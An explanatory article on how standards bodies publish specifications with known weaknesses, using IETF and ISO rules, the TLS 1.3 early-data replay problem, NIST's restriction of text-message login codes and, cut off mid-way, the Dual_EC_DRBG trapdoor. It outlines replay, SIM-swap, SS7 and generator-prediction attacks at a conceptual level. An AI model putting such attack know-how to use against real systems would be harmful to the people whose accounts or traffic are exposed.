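# Publishing technical standards for AI systems with known, unfixed weaknesses

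## When a standard may be published with a known weakness

A technical standard is a specification or set of requirements that a recognised body has agreed and published, usually so that products from different makers work together or reach a common level of safety. Standards bodies sometimes publish one knowing that part of it is weak and that nobody has a fix ready. This is defensible, because engineers need a stable text to build against, and a committee that waited for a flawless one would publish very little. The practice is harder to judge in artificial intelligence (AI), because some AI failures have no known remedy and standards for AI systems are already appearing.

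A known unresolved weakness is a flaw or gap that a standard's authors know of at publication, or learn of later, and have not repaired. Authors who acknowledge one can set out a remediation path, which states what will replace the weak part, who will do the work, and by when or on what trigger. They can also require a compensating measure, a safeguard outside the weak part that reduces the harm but leaves the weakness in place. Residual risk is the risk that remains after users have applied every required measure. A product conforms if it meets the standard's requirements, so where those requirements are weak, a conforming product can still be unsafe.

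### How a body agrees on a text

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body made up mostly of engineers, writes many of the protocols that carry internet traffic and publishes them in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). A working group drafts a specification in public and recommends it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, a committee of the IETF's chair and area directors, which approves or refuses it. Before deciding, the steering group must ask the whole community for comments in a "Last-Call". *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) requires this to last at least two weeks for an entry-level specification, or four if no working group proposed it. Anyone who thinks the working group has made a bad technical choice can appeal, ultimately to the Internet Architecture Board.

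The IETF works by "rough consensus" and does not count votes. According to the minutes of a July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026), Colin Perkins said that even a 99% majority cannot override a valid, unresolved technical objection. But a group can resolve an objection without removing its cause, so one engineer who has found a real flaw can rarely stop a document. Pete Resnick's 2014 essay *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* states that participants must address every issue but need not accommodate it. A group that has discussed a weakness thoroughly and decided to publish with a warning has addressed it.

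The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share procedural directives and vote by country. A draft International Standard passes when at least two-thirds of the votes from the responsible committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A draft can therefore pass even if a national body objects to a weakness in it.

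Some specifications become de facto standards through use, without any such procedure. The rules below do not bind the people who write these specifications.

### Four kinds of weakness

To compare cases, this section sorts weaknesses into four kinds by what anyone could do about them. The rules of the IETF, ISO and IEC do not use this division.

A missing feature is one the authors know how to specify but have left out. A first standard for electric kettles might cover the cord, handle and lid but leave automatic shut-off for the next edition, because the committee wanted to publish sooner.

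A flaw may also have a repair that is not ready yet. For example, a carmaker that recalls an airbag may have a sound replacement design but too few finished parts, so owners drive for months with the old airbag.

A known weakness can also be a deliberate trade-off. An emergency exit opens from the inside without a key, which helps a thief who hides in a shop until closing time. Building codes accept this because people have to be able to get out in a fire.

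The last kind of failure has no known fix. For example, a practised forger can copy a handwritten signature, and no rule about ink or paper will prevent it. Banks therefore rely on compensating measures, such as capping amounts, asking for a second form of verification and absorbing some losses.

What authors can honestly promise depends on which of these weaknesses the standard has. For the kettle and the airbag, they can give a date for a fix. For the emergency exit, they don't have to fix the weakness, but they must explain the trade-off plainly and say where it is a bad one. For the signature, they have no basis for giving a date, so the most they can offer is a limit on use, some compensating measures and a condition for reopening the text, such as the arrival of a better method.

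It can be hard to tell a deliberate trade-off from a failure with no fix, because authors who cannot repair a weakness have every reason to say they chose it. A rough test is whether a more expensive or less convenient version of the product would remove the weakness. A shop's unlocked fire exit is a trade-off by this test, because the shop could lock it and accept the consequences. Forgeable signatures are a failure with no fix, since a bank cannot buy an unforgeable one at any price. The test is imprecise because almost any failure disappears if one gives up the product altogether, and people will disagree about how much of its use a product can lose and still be the same product.

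### The IETF's rule in 1996, 2014 and 2026

The IETF has an explicit rule on publishing a Proposed Standard with known gaps. Proposed Standard is the entry level of the IETF's standards track, and most internet protocols are deployed at that level.

The first of the three texts is Bradner's (1996) *The Internet Standards Process*, better known as RFC 2026. Under its rules, a Proposed Standard "should have no known technical omissions" when measured against the requirements placed on it. The steering group could waive this if it considered the specification useful, necessary and timely even with the omission. Bradner also told implementers to treat every Proposed Standard as immature, and advised against deploying one anywhere that could not tolerate disruption. But he did not require anyone to tell readers that the steering group had granted a waiver or which omissions it covered.

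The word "omission" is narrow. It fits the kettle standard with no shut-off clause, but it fits much less well when a specification meets all its requirements and an attacker can still abuse it. If no requirement addressed the weakness, the specification hasn't omitted anything it was required to include.

The 1996 scheme provided some opportunity to fix a weak specification after publication. A specification would start as a Proposed Standard, become a Draft Standard once independent implementations worked together, and become an Internet Standard after wide and successful use. The steering group was supposed to review any specification that stalled along the way, but in practice it did not. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011), published as RFC 6410, removed the Draft Standard level and the annual review, explaining that the reviews had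 "not taken place" and that their absence had revealed no ill effects. That is weak evidence of harmlessness, since the reviews were when someone would have looked for ill effects. But nobody followed the rule, so keeping it would have protected no one.

The second text is RFC 7127, *Characterization of Proposed Standards*, which Kolkman (2014) wrote with Bradner and Sean Turner. It starts from the observation that specifications rarely advance beyond the entry level, Proposed Standard, and that most popular IETF protocols stay there for good. It therefore describes Proposed Standards as good enough to deploy on the internet, drops the advice to treat them as immature, and changes "should have no known technical omissions" to "will have". It also replaces the waiver with a short clause, headed "Further Considerations", under which the IETF may occasionally publish a Proposed Standard containing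 "areas of known limitations or challenges". In such cases the IETF will communicate any known issues "clearly and prominently", for instance in the abstract, the introduction or a separate section.

Participants were still settling that wording by email two months before publication. On 2 November, Barry (2013) called it "a fine way to put it" in *Re: Review of: Characterization of Proposed Standards*, and the published clause hardly differs from the version in that message.

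"Limitations or challenges" covers far more than "omissions", including all four kinds of weakness, even the kind that nobody can fix. Under the 2014 clause, readers also get a statement of what is wrong with the specific document, whereas the 1996 text gave them only a general caution about everything at that level. But the clause drops Bradner's test, which required the steering group to think the specification useful and necessary despite the gap. The IETF "may choose" to publish, with no stated criterion for choosing. The group still judges technical quality before it approves anything, but the clause doesn't require it to weigh the weakness against the need.

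The third text is the 2026 revision by Salz and Bradner, which combines RFC 2026 and its later amendments into one document. It is not yet an RFC. The IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page listed version 11, dated 1 July 2026, as in the working group's last call, which comes before the steering group's review. According to the IETF minutes, the editors left the July meeting with more changes to make. The group's mailing-list archive shows no newer version or publication notice between that meeting and 17 September 2026. Until the revision is approved, RFC 2026 as amended by RFC 7127 still applies.

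The revision changes very little about known weaknesses. Salz and Bradner carry over the 2014 clause almost word for word and move it into the definition of a Proposed Standard, where it now opens with "Notwithstanding the previous paragraph". This fixes an awkwardness in RFC 7127, which stated that a Proposed Standard will have no known omissions and later explained what happens when it has limitations. The clause's survival is not a fresh endorsement, because the IETF chartered the group to make only "narrow updates" and gave it no mandate to reconsider the policy. Slides the IETF published for the July meeting show that the editors removed clarifying text because it had no basis in the earlier documents.

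The revision also keeps, from 1996, a much heavier procedure for advancing a specification that misses some requirement of the process. The steering group must first determine that the likely benefits to the internet community outweigh the drawbacks. It has to consider the technical merit, the alternatives, the precedent an exception would set, and whether the exception could be narrower. It then publishes the proposed exception and holds a Last-Call of at least four weeks. A specification with a known technical weakness needs only ordinary review, provided its authors admit the weakness prominently, though one would expect the technical problem to get the heavier scrutiny.

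Authors can also limit where people use a specification. Salz and Bradner require every technical specification to state its scope, and a companion "Applicability Statement" can confine it to a particular setting, such as internet routers. The rules also define two labels for doubtful material, "Limited Use" and "Not Recommended", but reserve them for documents outside the standards track or retired from it. So a Proposed Standard with a serious known weakness can state a restriction only in its text, where a hurried reader may miss it.

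### Security considerations and residual risk

The IETF has had a more demanding rule for security weaknesses since 2003. Every RFC must contain a section called Security Considerations, and Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver's *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552) explains what belongs in it. Authors must state which attacks they treat as out of scope, and why. They must also state which in-scope attacks the protocol protects against and which it does not. They must consider at least eavesdropping, replay (sending a recorded message a second time), the insertion, deletion or alteration of messages, and an attacker who sits between the two parties. They must also identify possible denial-of-service attacks, which flood or jam a service until it stops working.

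Rescorla and Korver do not require a protocol to withstand all of these attacks. An author who writes that a protocol is open to replay has fully met the requirement, because the section is there to inform readers of such weaknesses.

They also ask for a clear description of the residual risk to the user or operator after the protections are in place, and they list sources of risk that authors tend to forget: a faulty implementation, a break in another protocol that this one relies on, a cipher that proves too weak, or a threat the specification never tried to handle. Authors should also discuss misuse, meaning the harm that follows when someone uses the protocol for a job it wasn't designed for. These last requests use "should" rather than the "must" that applies to the list of attacks, so under IETF usage authors may depart from them for a good reason.

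In RFC 3552, Rescorla and Korver ask for a complete Security Considerations section, which usually sits near the end of a long document. The 2014 clause calls for a prominent warning and gives the abstract and the introduction as examples of where to put it. But the clause also accepts "a separate section or statement", so an author could argue that the Security Considerations section already satisfies it. A developer who reads the first ten pages and starts coding may then never see the warning. The process documents are themselves rather brief on the subject. Although RFC 7127 permits publication with known limitations, its security section is a single sentence saying that the document does not directly affect the internet's security.

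### Documents for immature subjects at ISO and IEC

When a subject is not ready for a full International Standard, ISO and IEC mainly deal with it by publishing a different type of document. A committee can publish a Technical Specification if the technology is still developing, or if members cannot yet agree on a full standard but expect to. It can publish a Publicly Available Specification to meet an urgent market need. This takes only a simple majority of the committee's participating members who vote, compared with two-thirds for a Technical Specification. Both documents contain requirements, and a company can claim conformance to either.

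The lower status comes with a clock. Under ISO's rules the periods are these:

| Document | First review no later than | Maximum life |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | 5 years | No limit, with a review every 5 years |
| Technical Specification | 3 years | 6 years recommended |
| Publicly Available Specification | 3 years | 6 years, then conversion to another type or withdrawal |

IEC adds its own supplement to the shared directives, and its review periods can differ. At each review, the national bodies decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the document.

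The IETF's rough equivalent is its "Experimental" label, which has no expiry date and marks specifications that are part of a research or development effort. Salz and Bradner advise that, in general, only people actively involved in the experiment should use such a protocol.

Of these rules, ISO's review schedule comes closest to setting a deadline for repair, but it only requires a decision about the whole document, whether or not the document has a weakness. After three years, members can confirm a Technical Specification with the same gap in it or, if enough of them vote to do so, convert it into an International Standard without closing the gap. Still, the schedule guarantees that someone will reconsider the document, a guarantee the IETF gave up in 2011. The IETF does require a prominent statement of known issues, for which the ISO and IEC directives have no direct counterpart. An ISO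 reader learns from the cover that the subject is immature but may have to work out alone which part of the text is weak.

### Correcting a text after publication

The IETF never edits an RFC after publication. Readers can report errors, and the verified reports, called errata, appear in a list beside the document. An erratum can correct text that doesn't match what the community meant, but the steering group does not accept errata that would change the intended meaning. Errata therefore can't fix most known weaknesses. If a group deliberately published a risky option with a warning, the text is what the group intended, and changing it takes a new RFC and a new round of consensus.

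Errata also matter when a specification moves up from Proposed Standard to Internet Standard. Salz and Bradner list the criteria as at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use, no errata that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones, no unused features that add much complexity, and evidence that any necessary patents can be licensed. A specification could meet all these criteria even if every implementation had the same security hole. The steering group could still refuse to advance it on grounds of technical quality, but checking the criteria would not reveal the hole.

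ISO and IEC use a corrigendum to correct mistakes in a text and an amendment to change or add to what members agreed. Larger changes call for a new edition. Withdrawal takes the document out of force. The IETF's equivalent is to reclassify a specification as "Historic".

None of these steps reaches the installed base, the products already in use that a change would break or leave behind. Salz and Bradner allow old and new versions of an Internet Standard to coexist for the sake of an installed base, provided a document explains how the two relate. A weak old version can therefore remain a standard indefinitely. Repairs can be slow even without that complication. In November 2026 the IETF announced that it had approved a Proposed Standard titled *JOSE: Deprecate 'none' and 'RSA1_5'*. JOSE is a family of formats for signing and encrypting data that web services exchange. The option "none" leaves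 a message unsigned, and "RSA1_5" is an old encryption method with attacks known since 1998. Both had been in the JOSE specifications since 2015.

### No date and no owner

An IETF author who follows all of these rules will tell readers prominently what is wrong and describe the residual risk. But neither the 2014 clause nor the 2026 revision requires the author to give a repair date, name someone responsible for the repair, or specify an event that would reopen the text. Working groups usually close when they finish their documents, so the people who understood the weakness best may have dispersed by the time a repair becomes possible. ISO and IEC committees last longer, so people can still write to them about a weakness, but their directives do not make anyone responsible for a particular flaw either.

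There are reasonable grounds for not requiring a repair plan. A body of volunteers cannot order anybody to do research, and a deadline for solving an unsolved problem is meaningless. Requiring one might also teach authors to keep quiet about weaknesses. These arguments are good for the forged signature, but much weaker for the missing shut-off clause and the airbag on order, where somebody knows what to do next and could say who will do it and in which month. The rules do not distinguish between these kinds of weakness, so they excuse authors from giving a repair plan even where the arguments do not hold.

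The rules also set no limit on severity. The IETF's clause does not forbid publication over any weakness, however severe, once the authors have disclosed it, and it does not require compensating measures. It does not mention conformance either, so a supplier can advertise full compliance with a specification whose first page warns against relying on it. A regulator can do more about this than a standards body can. The European Commission can restrict the legal benefit of following a harmonised standard (a European standard written at its request to support an EU law) where the text falls short. The IETF, ISO and IEC have no such power over products, so they have to address a weakness mostly through the wording of the document.

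## TLS 1.3: a replay weakness published with conditions of use

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts most web traffic. The IETF published version 1.3 as a Proposed Standard, RFC 8446, in August 2018. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018) describes an optional feature called early data, which speeds up repeat visits, and warns that an attacker can deliver the same early data to a website more than once. The working group had no complete fix, so it published rules on when anyone may use the feature.

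### What early data gains and loses

Before a client (usually a browser or an app) and a server can exchange encrypted data, they have to agree on keys, in a step called the handshake. In an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection, the client first sends a ClientHello message, which contains a fresh random number and half of a key exchange. The server answers with a ServerHello, which contains its own random number and the other half. Both sides then compute the keys from these messages. The client therefore waits one round trip, the time it takes for a message to reach the server and the answer to come back, before it sends its request.

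A returning client can send a request without waiting for the handshake to finish. After the first handshake, the server can give the client a ticket that identifies a secret key they now share. On the next visit, the client encrypts its request under keys derived from that secret and sends it with the ClientHello. The server uses the ticket to find the secret, decrypts the request and can act on it at once. Engineers call this 0-RTT, for "zero round-trip time".

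The server's random number normally makes a recorded message useless to an attacker. It changes with every connection and the keys depend on it, so the server cannot decrypt a message recorded from an earlier connection. But the client sends early data before hearing from the server, so the keys for that data cannot depend on the server's new random number. The server can therefore decrypt an exact copy of the client's first message just as well as the original, and an attacker can send that copy without knowing what it contains.

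A better message format would not prevent replay. To prove that a message is new, the client has to include something new from the server, and fetching that takes the round trip that early data is meant to save. The server could instead remember every first message and refuse repeats, but Rescorla warns that this may take "potentially undue amounts of state". In *Replay Attacks on Zero Round-Trip Time*, Fischlin and Günther (2017) examined drafts of TLS 1.3 and Google's QUIC protocol and found that the designers of both had accepted replay as inevitable.

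Early data can also lose forward secrecy, which prevents someone who steals a key later from decrypting traffic recorded earlier. The keys that encrypt this data come only from the ticket's secret, so anyone who steals that secret can read any early data sent under it.

### A payment that arrives twice

Suppose a bank has servers in Dublin and Frankfurt, and each can read tickets that the other issued. A customer's app uses early data to send an instruction to pay a plumber £50. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi network copies the encrypted message. The Dublin server receives the original and pays the plumber. The attacker then sends the copy to the Frankfurt server, which has no record of the message and accepts the ticket, so it pays the plumber another £50.

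The attacker could not read the instruction, raise the amount or redirect the money. He could only make the bank carry out the same instruction again, which is harmful if it is a payment but harmless if it is a request for the bank's opening hours.

The bank might try to prevent this by making each site refuse the other's tickets. The attacker then sends the first message to both sites and blocks Dublin's reply. Dublin makes the payment, but Frankfurt cannot use the ticket, so it requests a full handshake, which the app completes. From the app's side, the bank appears not to have received the instruction, so the app probably sends it again with full protection, and Frankfurt pays too. The second instruction is a genuine new message from the customer's app, so TLS cannot recognise it as a duplicate. Rescorla accepts that TLS cannot prevent this version of the attack and leaves prevention to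 the application. The bank could, for instance, put a unique reference in every payment and check it against a ledger that both sites share.

### The conditions in the specification

Rescorla put the warning on page 19 of 160, straight after the description of early data, and labelled it "IMPORTANT NOTE". It lists the two guarantees that early data lacks, forward secrecy and protection against replay between connections. The Security Considerations section is a single sentence that mostly refers readers to the appendices, but a developer who reads only the overview will still see the warning.

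The specification then offers servers three defences:

| Defence | What the server does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use tickets | Deletes each ticket from a database once a client has used it | All the servers must share the database, so fewer clients get the fast route |
| ClientHello recording | Stores a value from each first message for a short time and refuses repeats | Distant sites can rarely keep one consistent record |
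| Freshness check | Estimates when the client sent the message and refuses old ones | An attacker can still replay the message within the permitted window |

Clocks differ and networks delay messages, so the window for internet clients has to be around ten seconds. Rescorla notes that a fast attacker could fit billions of replays into that window, so a freshness check is not enough by itself. Its main benefit is that a server that refuses old messages only has to keep a record of recent ones. Where sites cannot share this record, the best arrangement is to let only one of them accept early data for any given ticket. In the example, the Frankfurt site would refuse early data sent with a Dublin ticket and ask for a full handshake. This stops simple copying but not the attack that exploits the app's retry.

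The standard requires only that each server instance, such as one machine, accept the same early data at most once. Servers "should" provide stronger protection, but they don't have to. A bank with 200 machines could therefore conform to the standard and still process the same payment to the plumber 200 times.

Rescorla partly compensates for this with rules for clients, TLS software and application protocols. Clients must limit early data to messages that are safe to repeat, because they cannot know which defences a server has. TLS software must not enable early data, or automatically resend early data that a server has refused, unless the application tells it to. An application protocol may use early data only if a separate document, called a profile, identifies which messages are safe to send this way and what to do if the server refuses them.

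### The profile for HTTP

A month later, in September 2018, the IETF published the profile for HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages. *Using Early Data in HTTP* (RFC 8470) is a Proposed Standard written by Thomson, Nottingham and Tarreau (2018), who worked for a browser maker and two companies whose products deliver web traffic.

The profile first limits what the client can send. Unless it has other information, a client may send early data only with HTTP methods defined as safe, meaning they aren't supposed to change anything on the server. Fetching a page uses a safe method, but a payment normally uses one called POST, which isn't safe, so a browser that follows the profile would not have sent the plumber's £50 early.

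Thomson and colleagues also give the server ways to protect itself. It can reject early data altogether, but must then discard every request sent that way. It can also hold a request until the handshake finishes, which gives some assurance that the request is not a replay. Or it can answer with a new status code, 425 (Too Early), which signals the client to resend the request after the handshake. Because many sites sit behind a proxy that handles TLS for them, the profile also defines a header with which the proxy can mark a request as having arrived early. The site needs this information because, as Thomson and colleagues point out, only the server that owns a resource can determine how much harm a repeated request would do.

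Browser makers tried this out before publication. In a bug report titled *Implement 425 (Too Early)*, a developer called dragana recorded the new status code as done for Firefox 58 and was already worried about servers that would send it in reply to requests that weren't early.

### The objections in 2017 and 2018

The most detailed objection came late, on 2 May 2017, when Colm MacCárthaigh, an Amazon engineer, sent the working group a summary of a review his team had done while adding TLS 1.3 to s2n, a TLS library. In the message, *Security review of TLS1.3 0-RTT* (MacCárthaigh, 2017), he described five attacks and concluded that the draft's treatment of replay was "not workably secure".

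Two of the attacks showed that replaying early data differed greatly from the duplication that attackers could already cause by making clients retry. A third concerned idempotent requests, which have the same effect however often a server receives them. Engineers had assumed that these were safe to repeat, but MacCárthaigh argued that they were safe only if they also left no measurable trace, which he thought impractical. In an example from the published standard, an attacker replays a victim's request to a cache, a server that keeps copies of popular pages, then requests a page himself and times the reply. A fast reply suggests that the victim had requested the same page. The last two attacks defeated a common way of limiting abusive traffic and gave eavesdroppers another way to guess what people were reading.

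MacCárthaigh wanted a rule that servers must prevent replay. He also showed that a server can have both forward secrecy and the speed of 0-RTT if it keeps its tickets in a database and accepts each one only once.

Others thought that he was asking TLS to do the application's job. One participant, Erik, replied that many web clients already resend requests such as payments after a network error, and that if the client doesn't, the user will click reload. On this view, the best protection is an application that can recognise duplicates whatever caused them. This is a good argument for building such applications, but a less persuasive one for leaving replay possible in TLS, because an attacker with a copied message can resend it far more often than a customer clicking reload.

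Rescorla asked the group to stop debating philosophy and look at changes to the text. He proposed that servers "should" have a defence against replay, and that the specification should explain the two main kinds. He also backed a change that would let database-style tickets provide forward secrecy. By July a new draft, Rescorla (2017), also titled *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, contained the "should", the explanations and a separate key for every ticket. MacCárthaigh had asked for a "must" covering the whole service, but the one added in the final RFC only requires each machine to accept early data at most once. The RFC also added a paragraph on attacks that use many replays of a harmless request.

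The steering group opened its Last Call on 15 February 2018. In the thread, *Last Call: The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2018), MacCárthaigh reported that most vendors did not intend to use single-use tickets, although most planned some defence beyond the time window. He was "disappointed by the unfortunate preference for cost-saving over robust security" and expected real failures to follow. He still strongly supported publication, arguing that version 1.3 was much better than 1.2 in other respects and that delay would leave users on older versions for longer. Stephen Farrell agreed but predicted that "we'll live to regret 0-RTT". Kathleen Moriarty, the area director responsible for the document, wasn't happy with the feature either but felt bound by the group's decision.

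Nobody in that exchange claimed the objections had gone away. The group heard them, changed the text and kept the feature, so it addressed the issue without accommodating it. The IETF had also made a clash likely from the start. According to MacCárthaigh, under its charter, the working group had both to aim for one or zero round trips on repeat connections and to maintain existing security features.

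### The unencrypted server name

The IETF handled a second weakness in TLS 1.3 differently. One server often hosts many websites, so the client has to name the site it wants before the server can choose the right certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. The client sends that name in the ClientHello, before the two sides have agreed on keys, so anyone watching the connection can read it. Bortzmeyer (2026), in *RFC 9849 : TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and notes that censors use the exposed name, for example in Russia.

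Users had no simple way to opt out of sending the server name. Rescorla's TLS 1.3 standard requires TLS software to support sending it wherever the application can use it, and allows a server to refuse clients that leave it out. But unlike with the replay of early data, engineers could hope to remove the exposure of the name without giving up what made the feature useful.

The first step was to agree on what a repair had to do, which Christian Huitema's RFC 8744 set out in 2020. One requirement was that protected connections should not stand out from ordinary ones, since a censor could otherwise block them all. The repair, Encrypted Client Hello, is a Proposed Standard. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026) announced it on 4 March 2026, about seven and a half years after TLS 1.3. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) has the client encrypt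 its ClientHello under the server's public key. The client needs that key before it connects, and a companion document, RFC 9848, *Bootstrapping TLS Encrypted ClientHello with DNS* (2026), explains how to fetch it from the internet's directory of domain names.

The specification for the repair is finished, but it protects a connection only when both the client and the server support it, so older TLS 1.3 software will go on revealing the name. The early-data weakness has had no such repair. Rescorla (2026) revised the whole TLS 1.3 specification as RFC 9846, dated May 2026, and kept a section on early data and replay with the same three defences.

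That difference follows from the kinds of weakness involved. The exposed name was a flaw whose repair was not ready in 2018. Early data is mostly a deliberate trade-off, because an operator can remove the replay risk by giving up the saved round trip, or reduce it by using a shared database. There were also people to finish the name repair, since the TLS working group continued after 2018 and Rescorla worked on both the original standard and the repair.

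### Why documentation was workable

It helped that the TLS 1.3 specification could describe fairly precisely what an attacker gains from early data. The attacker can repeat a message but cannot read it, alter it, or pass early data off as fully protected data. A bank can therefore check whether each of its requests would do harm if it arrived twice. MacCárthaigh's third attack complicates this check, because repeating even a harmless request may reveal something, but engineers can still describe the problem and test for it.

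Servers can also easily refuse early data. A server that ignores it completes an ordinary handshake and loses only the time it would have saved, so no one has to accept the risk to stay compatible with existing software. This is probably the most important of the conditions, because an operator who doesn't understand the warning can stay safe by doing nothing. In OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, for example, an application gets early data only if its developers call new functions written for the purpose, according to Trail of Bits' *What Application Developers Need To Know About TLS Early Data (0RTT)* (2019).

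The specification also relies on skilled readers, and here the case is weaker. Specialists write the TLS libraries, and many of them helped to draft the standard, but application developers and website operators decide whether a particular request is safe to repeat. Most of those developers and operators have never read an RFC. Trail of Bits told developers who use OpenSSL directly that they would have to write some of the controls themselves and think carefully about how their sessions resist replay. Even an operator who did read the standard could still be unsure how to follow it. In *More info on ssl_early_data security*, Sam Bull asked the developers of the nginx web server for clearer documentation because he had found the "at most once" rule and could not tell how to use their early-data setting safely.

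## Two NIST standards: text-message codes and the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator

A website that refuses TLS early data loses only a little speed, so the IETF could leave the decision to each site. Login codes sent by text message were harder to give up. Many companies already relied on them as the main second check on an account by 2016, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed phasing them out. NIST kept the codes in its standard but set requirements for their use. In 2006, it had published a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, whose weakness may have been deliberate. NIST kept the generator in a standard for more than seven years without setting similar requirements.

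NIST is a government agency, and US federal agencies have to follow its security guidelines. Companies don't have to, but many follow them closely, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *NIST Recommends Against SMS as Second Authentication Factor* (2016).

### How an attacker gets the code

Suppose a woman logs in to a government pensions site. She types her password, then a six-digit code that the site texts to her phone. The code is meant to prove that she has the phone. An attacker who has stolen her password also needs the code, but he can get it without touching the phone.

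He can ring her mobile carrier, pretend to be her and have her number moved to his device. He can also redirect the message by exploiting flaws in SS7, the system telephone companies use to route calls and texts. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, a guide to the standard, lists both methods. If her number belongs to an internet calling service, he may only need the password to that account, so the site is in effect checking two passwords. Or he can build a fake pensions site, wait for her to enter the code there, and type it into the real one.

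NIST singled out text messages even though the fake site works just as well against codes from an app. It explained in a July 2016 blog post that it worried most about attacks that someone could carry out remotely and on many people at once. A thief has to steal a phone in person, and the owner soon notices. But researchers had shown that intercepting or redirecting texts in bulk was becoming easier and more reliable.

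### From "deprecated" to "restricted"

The 2016 draft of the guideline, SP 800-63B, called text-message codes "deprecated", but press reports quoted it differently on the codes' future. MacRumors' *New U.S. Guidelines Could Halt Use of SMS for Two-Factor Authentication* (2016) quoted it as saying the codes "will no longer be allowed" in future releases. Defense Daily's *Latest NIST Digital Authentication Guideline Draft Nixes Some Two-Factor Authentication* quoted it as saying they "may no longer be allowed". Both quotations could be accurate, because NIST was revising the draft in public at the time.

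In the July blog post, Paul Grassi, a senior adviser at NIST, explained that deprecation meant "you can use this puppy for now, but it's on its way out". NIST did not propose removing text-message codes immediately, because a password plus a text was still much safer than a password alone and agencies needed time to budget for new systems.

NIST's *Draft Special Publication 800-63-3 Digital Identity Guideline*, a set of slides, counts more than 250 comments on the whole set of guidelines between May and September 2016, before a formal comment period in early 2017. When NIST published the final text in June 2017, it called text-message codes "restricted" instead of "deprecated". NIST did not commit to ever removing them. It reserved the right to adjust their status as threats and the telephone network changed, which could mean relaxing the restriction or tightening it.

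NIST (2022) later explained in its frequently asked questions that it wanted the label to mark login methods that become less reliable as threats evolve, and that it borrowed the idea from its own cryptographers. According to the guide to the standard, NIST removes a method in severe cases and restricts it when continued use carries a lower immediate risk. In the 2017 text, it removed security questions and codes sent by email. The guide also advises against using restricted methods in new systems, but the standard's binding rules on restricted methods do not include that advice.

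None of this explains why NIST announced that it would drop text-message codes but then only restricted them, with no end date. SAP, a software company that then sold text-message delivery to businesses, wrote in a blog post that CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, and others had lobbied NIST heavily. "Something must have worked," SAP concluded. Lobbying may well have mattered, but SAP had an interest in the outcome and offered no evidence except that the change came after the lobbying. It also celebrated the final text without mentioning that the codes were now restricted.

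### What a restricted method requires

Under the 2017 rules, an organisation that uses text-message codes has to assess and accept the risk, and acknowledge that the risk will probably grow. If it decides that the risk to anyone is unacceptable, it must stop using them. The organisation that runs the accounts must also:

1. offer users at least one unrestricted way to log in at the same level of security;
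2. give them meaningful notice of the risks and of the alternatives;
3. cover the additional risk to users in its risk assessment;
4. write a migration plan in case text-message codes become unacceptable, and include it in its digital identity acceptance statement, the document that records its decisions about login security.

These duties go well beyond what the IETF asks of anyone who publishes or uses a weak specification. The TLS warning about early data is for developers, and a bank's customers will never see it. NIST requires a warning to the person whose account is at risk, reasoning that users should take part in the decision. Offering another way to log in probably matters more than the warning, which is of little use to someone who has no alternative.

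The migration plan is the closest thing here to a remediation path. But NIST asks each organisation to prepare for the method's withdrawal without setting a date for it, so the plan is easy to write and then forget. If NIST ever does withdraw the method, organisations that followed the rules will already have a plan to work from.

Text-message codes are a deliberate trade-off, because stronger methods exist and an organisation can switch to them with some expense and inconvenience. NIST could therefore have set a date for ending use of the codes without waiting for a new method, but some people would have lost access to their accounts.

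### The 2025 revision

NIST replaced the 2017 text in July 2025, after drafts in 2022 and 2024. The new version, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), still allows codes sent over the telephone network and still classes this method as restricted. It is now the only restricted method. The guidelines allow restricted methods, which are less secure, because they "remain necessary for some government-to-public applications".

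Temoshok and colleagues strengthened the alternatives. A service that requires two factors must now offer at least one option that resists phishing, so that a fake site cannot collect anything usable on the real one. Organisations must also make other methods available to everyone, because some people live where phone coverage is poor. But the section on telephone codes drops the 2017 requirement to check that a number belongs to a specific physical device, and the new rules explicitly allow wired telephone lines.

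The same revision banned a different method. Until 2025, a service could show a code on two screens and ask the user to approve the login if the codes matched. Attackers sent so many of these requests that tired users approved one to make them stop. NIST now requires users to copy the code from one screen to the other instead. This works on the same phone and costs very little, which is probably why NIST could ban the old method but not text-message codes.

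It is hard to tell how much the restriction has reduced the use of text-message codes. NIST does not require agencies to submit their migration plans or report how many people still log in this way, so the rule produces no usage figures. Companies outside government can ignore the restriction and offer their customers only text-message codes.

Large suppliers may be starting to drop text-message codes. REN-ISAC, which shares security warnings among universities and research networks, has advised its members that Microsoft will disable the text and voice codes it supplies for Entra ID, its login service for organisations, on 1 February 2027. That would be almost ten years after the restriction began. The notice describes the change as in line with NIST's guideline, but it also cites number theft, SS7 and phishing, so Microsoft had reasons of its own to act. The restriction may have given suppliers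 a respectable reason to drop the codes, but the evidence doesn't show that it made them do so.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG can be predicted

Encryption software needs numbers that nobody else can guess, because it makes its secret keys from them. A generator such as Dual_EC_DRBG starts with a small amount of true randomness and expands it into a long stream of numbers. It holds a secret number, called the state, and at each step uses it to produce output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can compute all later output, including the keys made from it.

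Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding *t* copies of a point P together gives a point written *t*P. A computer can work out *t*P quickly even when *t* has almost 80 digits, but no one knows a practical way to find *t* from P and *t*P.

The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If *t* is the current state, the generator does two things with it:

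- It computes *t*Q and outputs the first coordinate of that point, leaving off 16 of its 256 bits.
- It computes *t*P and keeps the first coordinate of that point as the next state.

An outsider sees most of *t*Q and cannot get from there to *t*. But suppose he knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. If *d* were 3, so that P was three Qs, then five Ps would equal three lots of five Qs. The same holds for any numbers:

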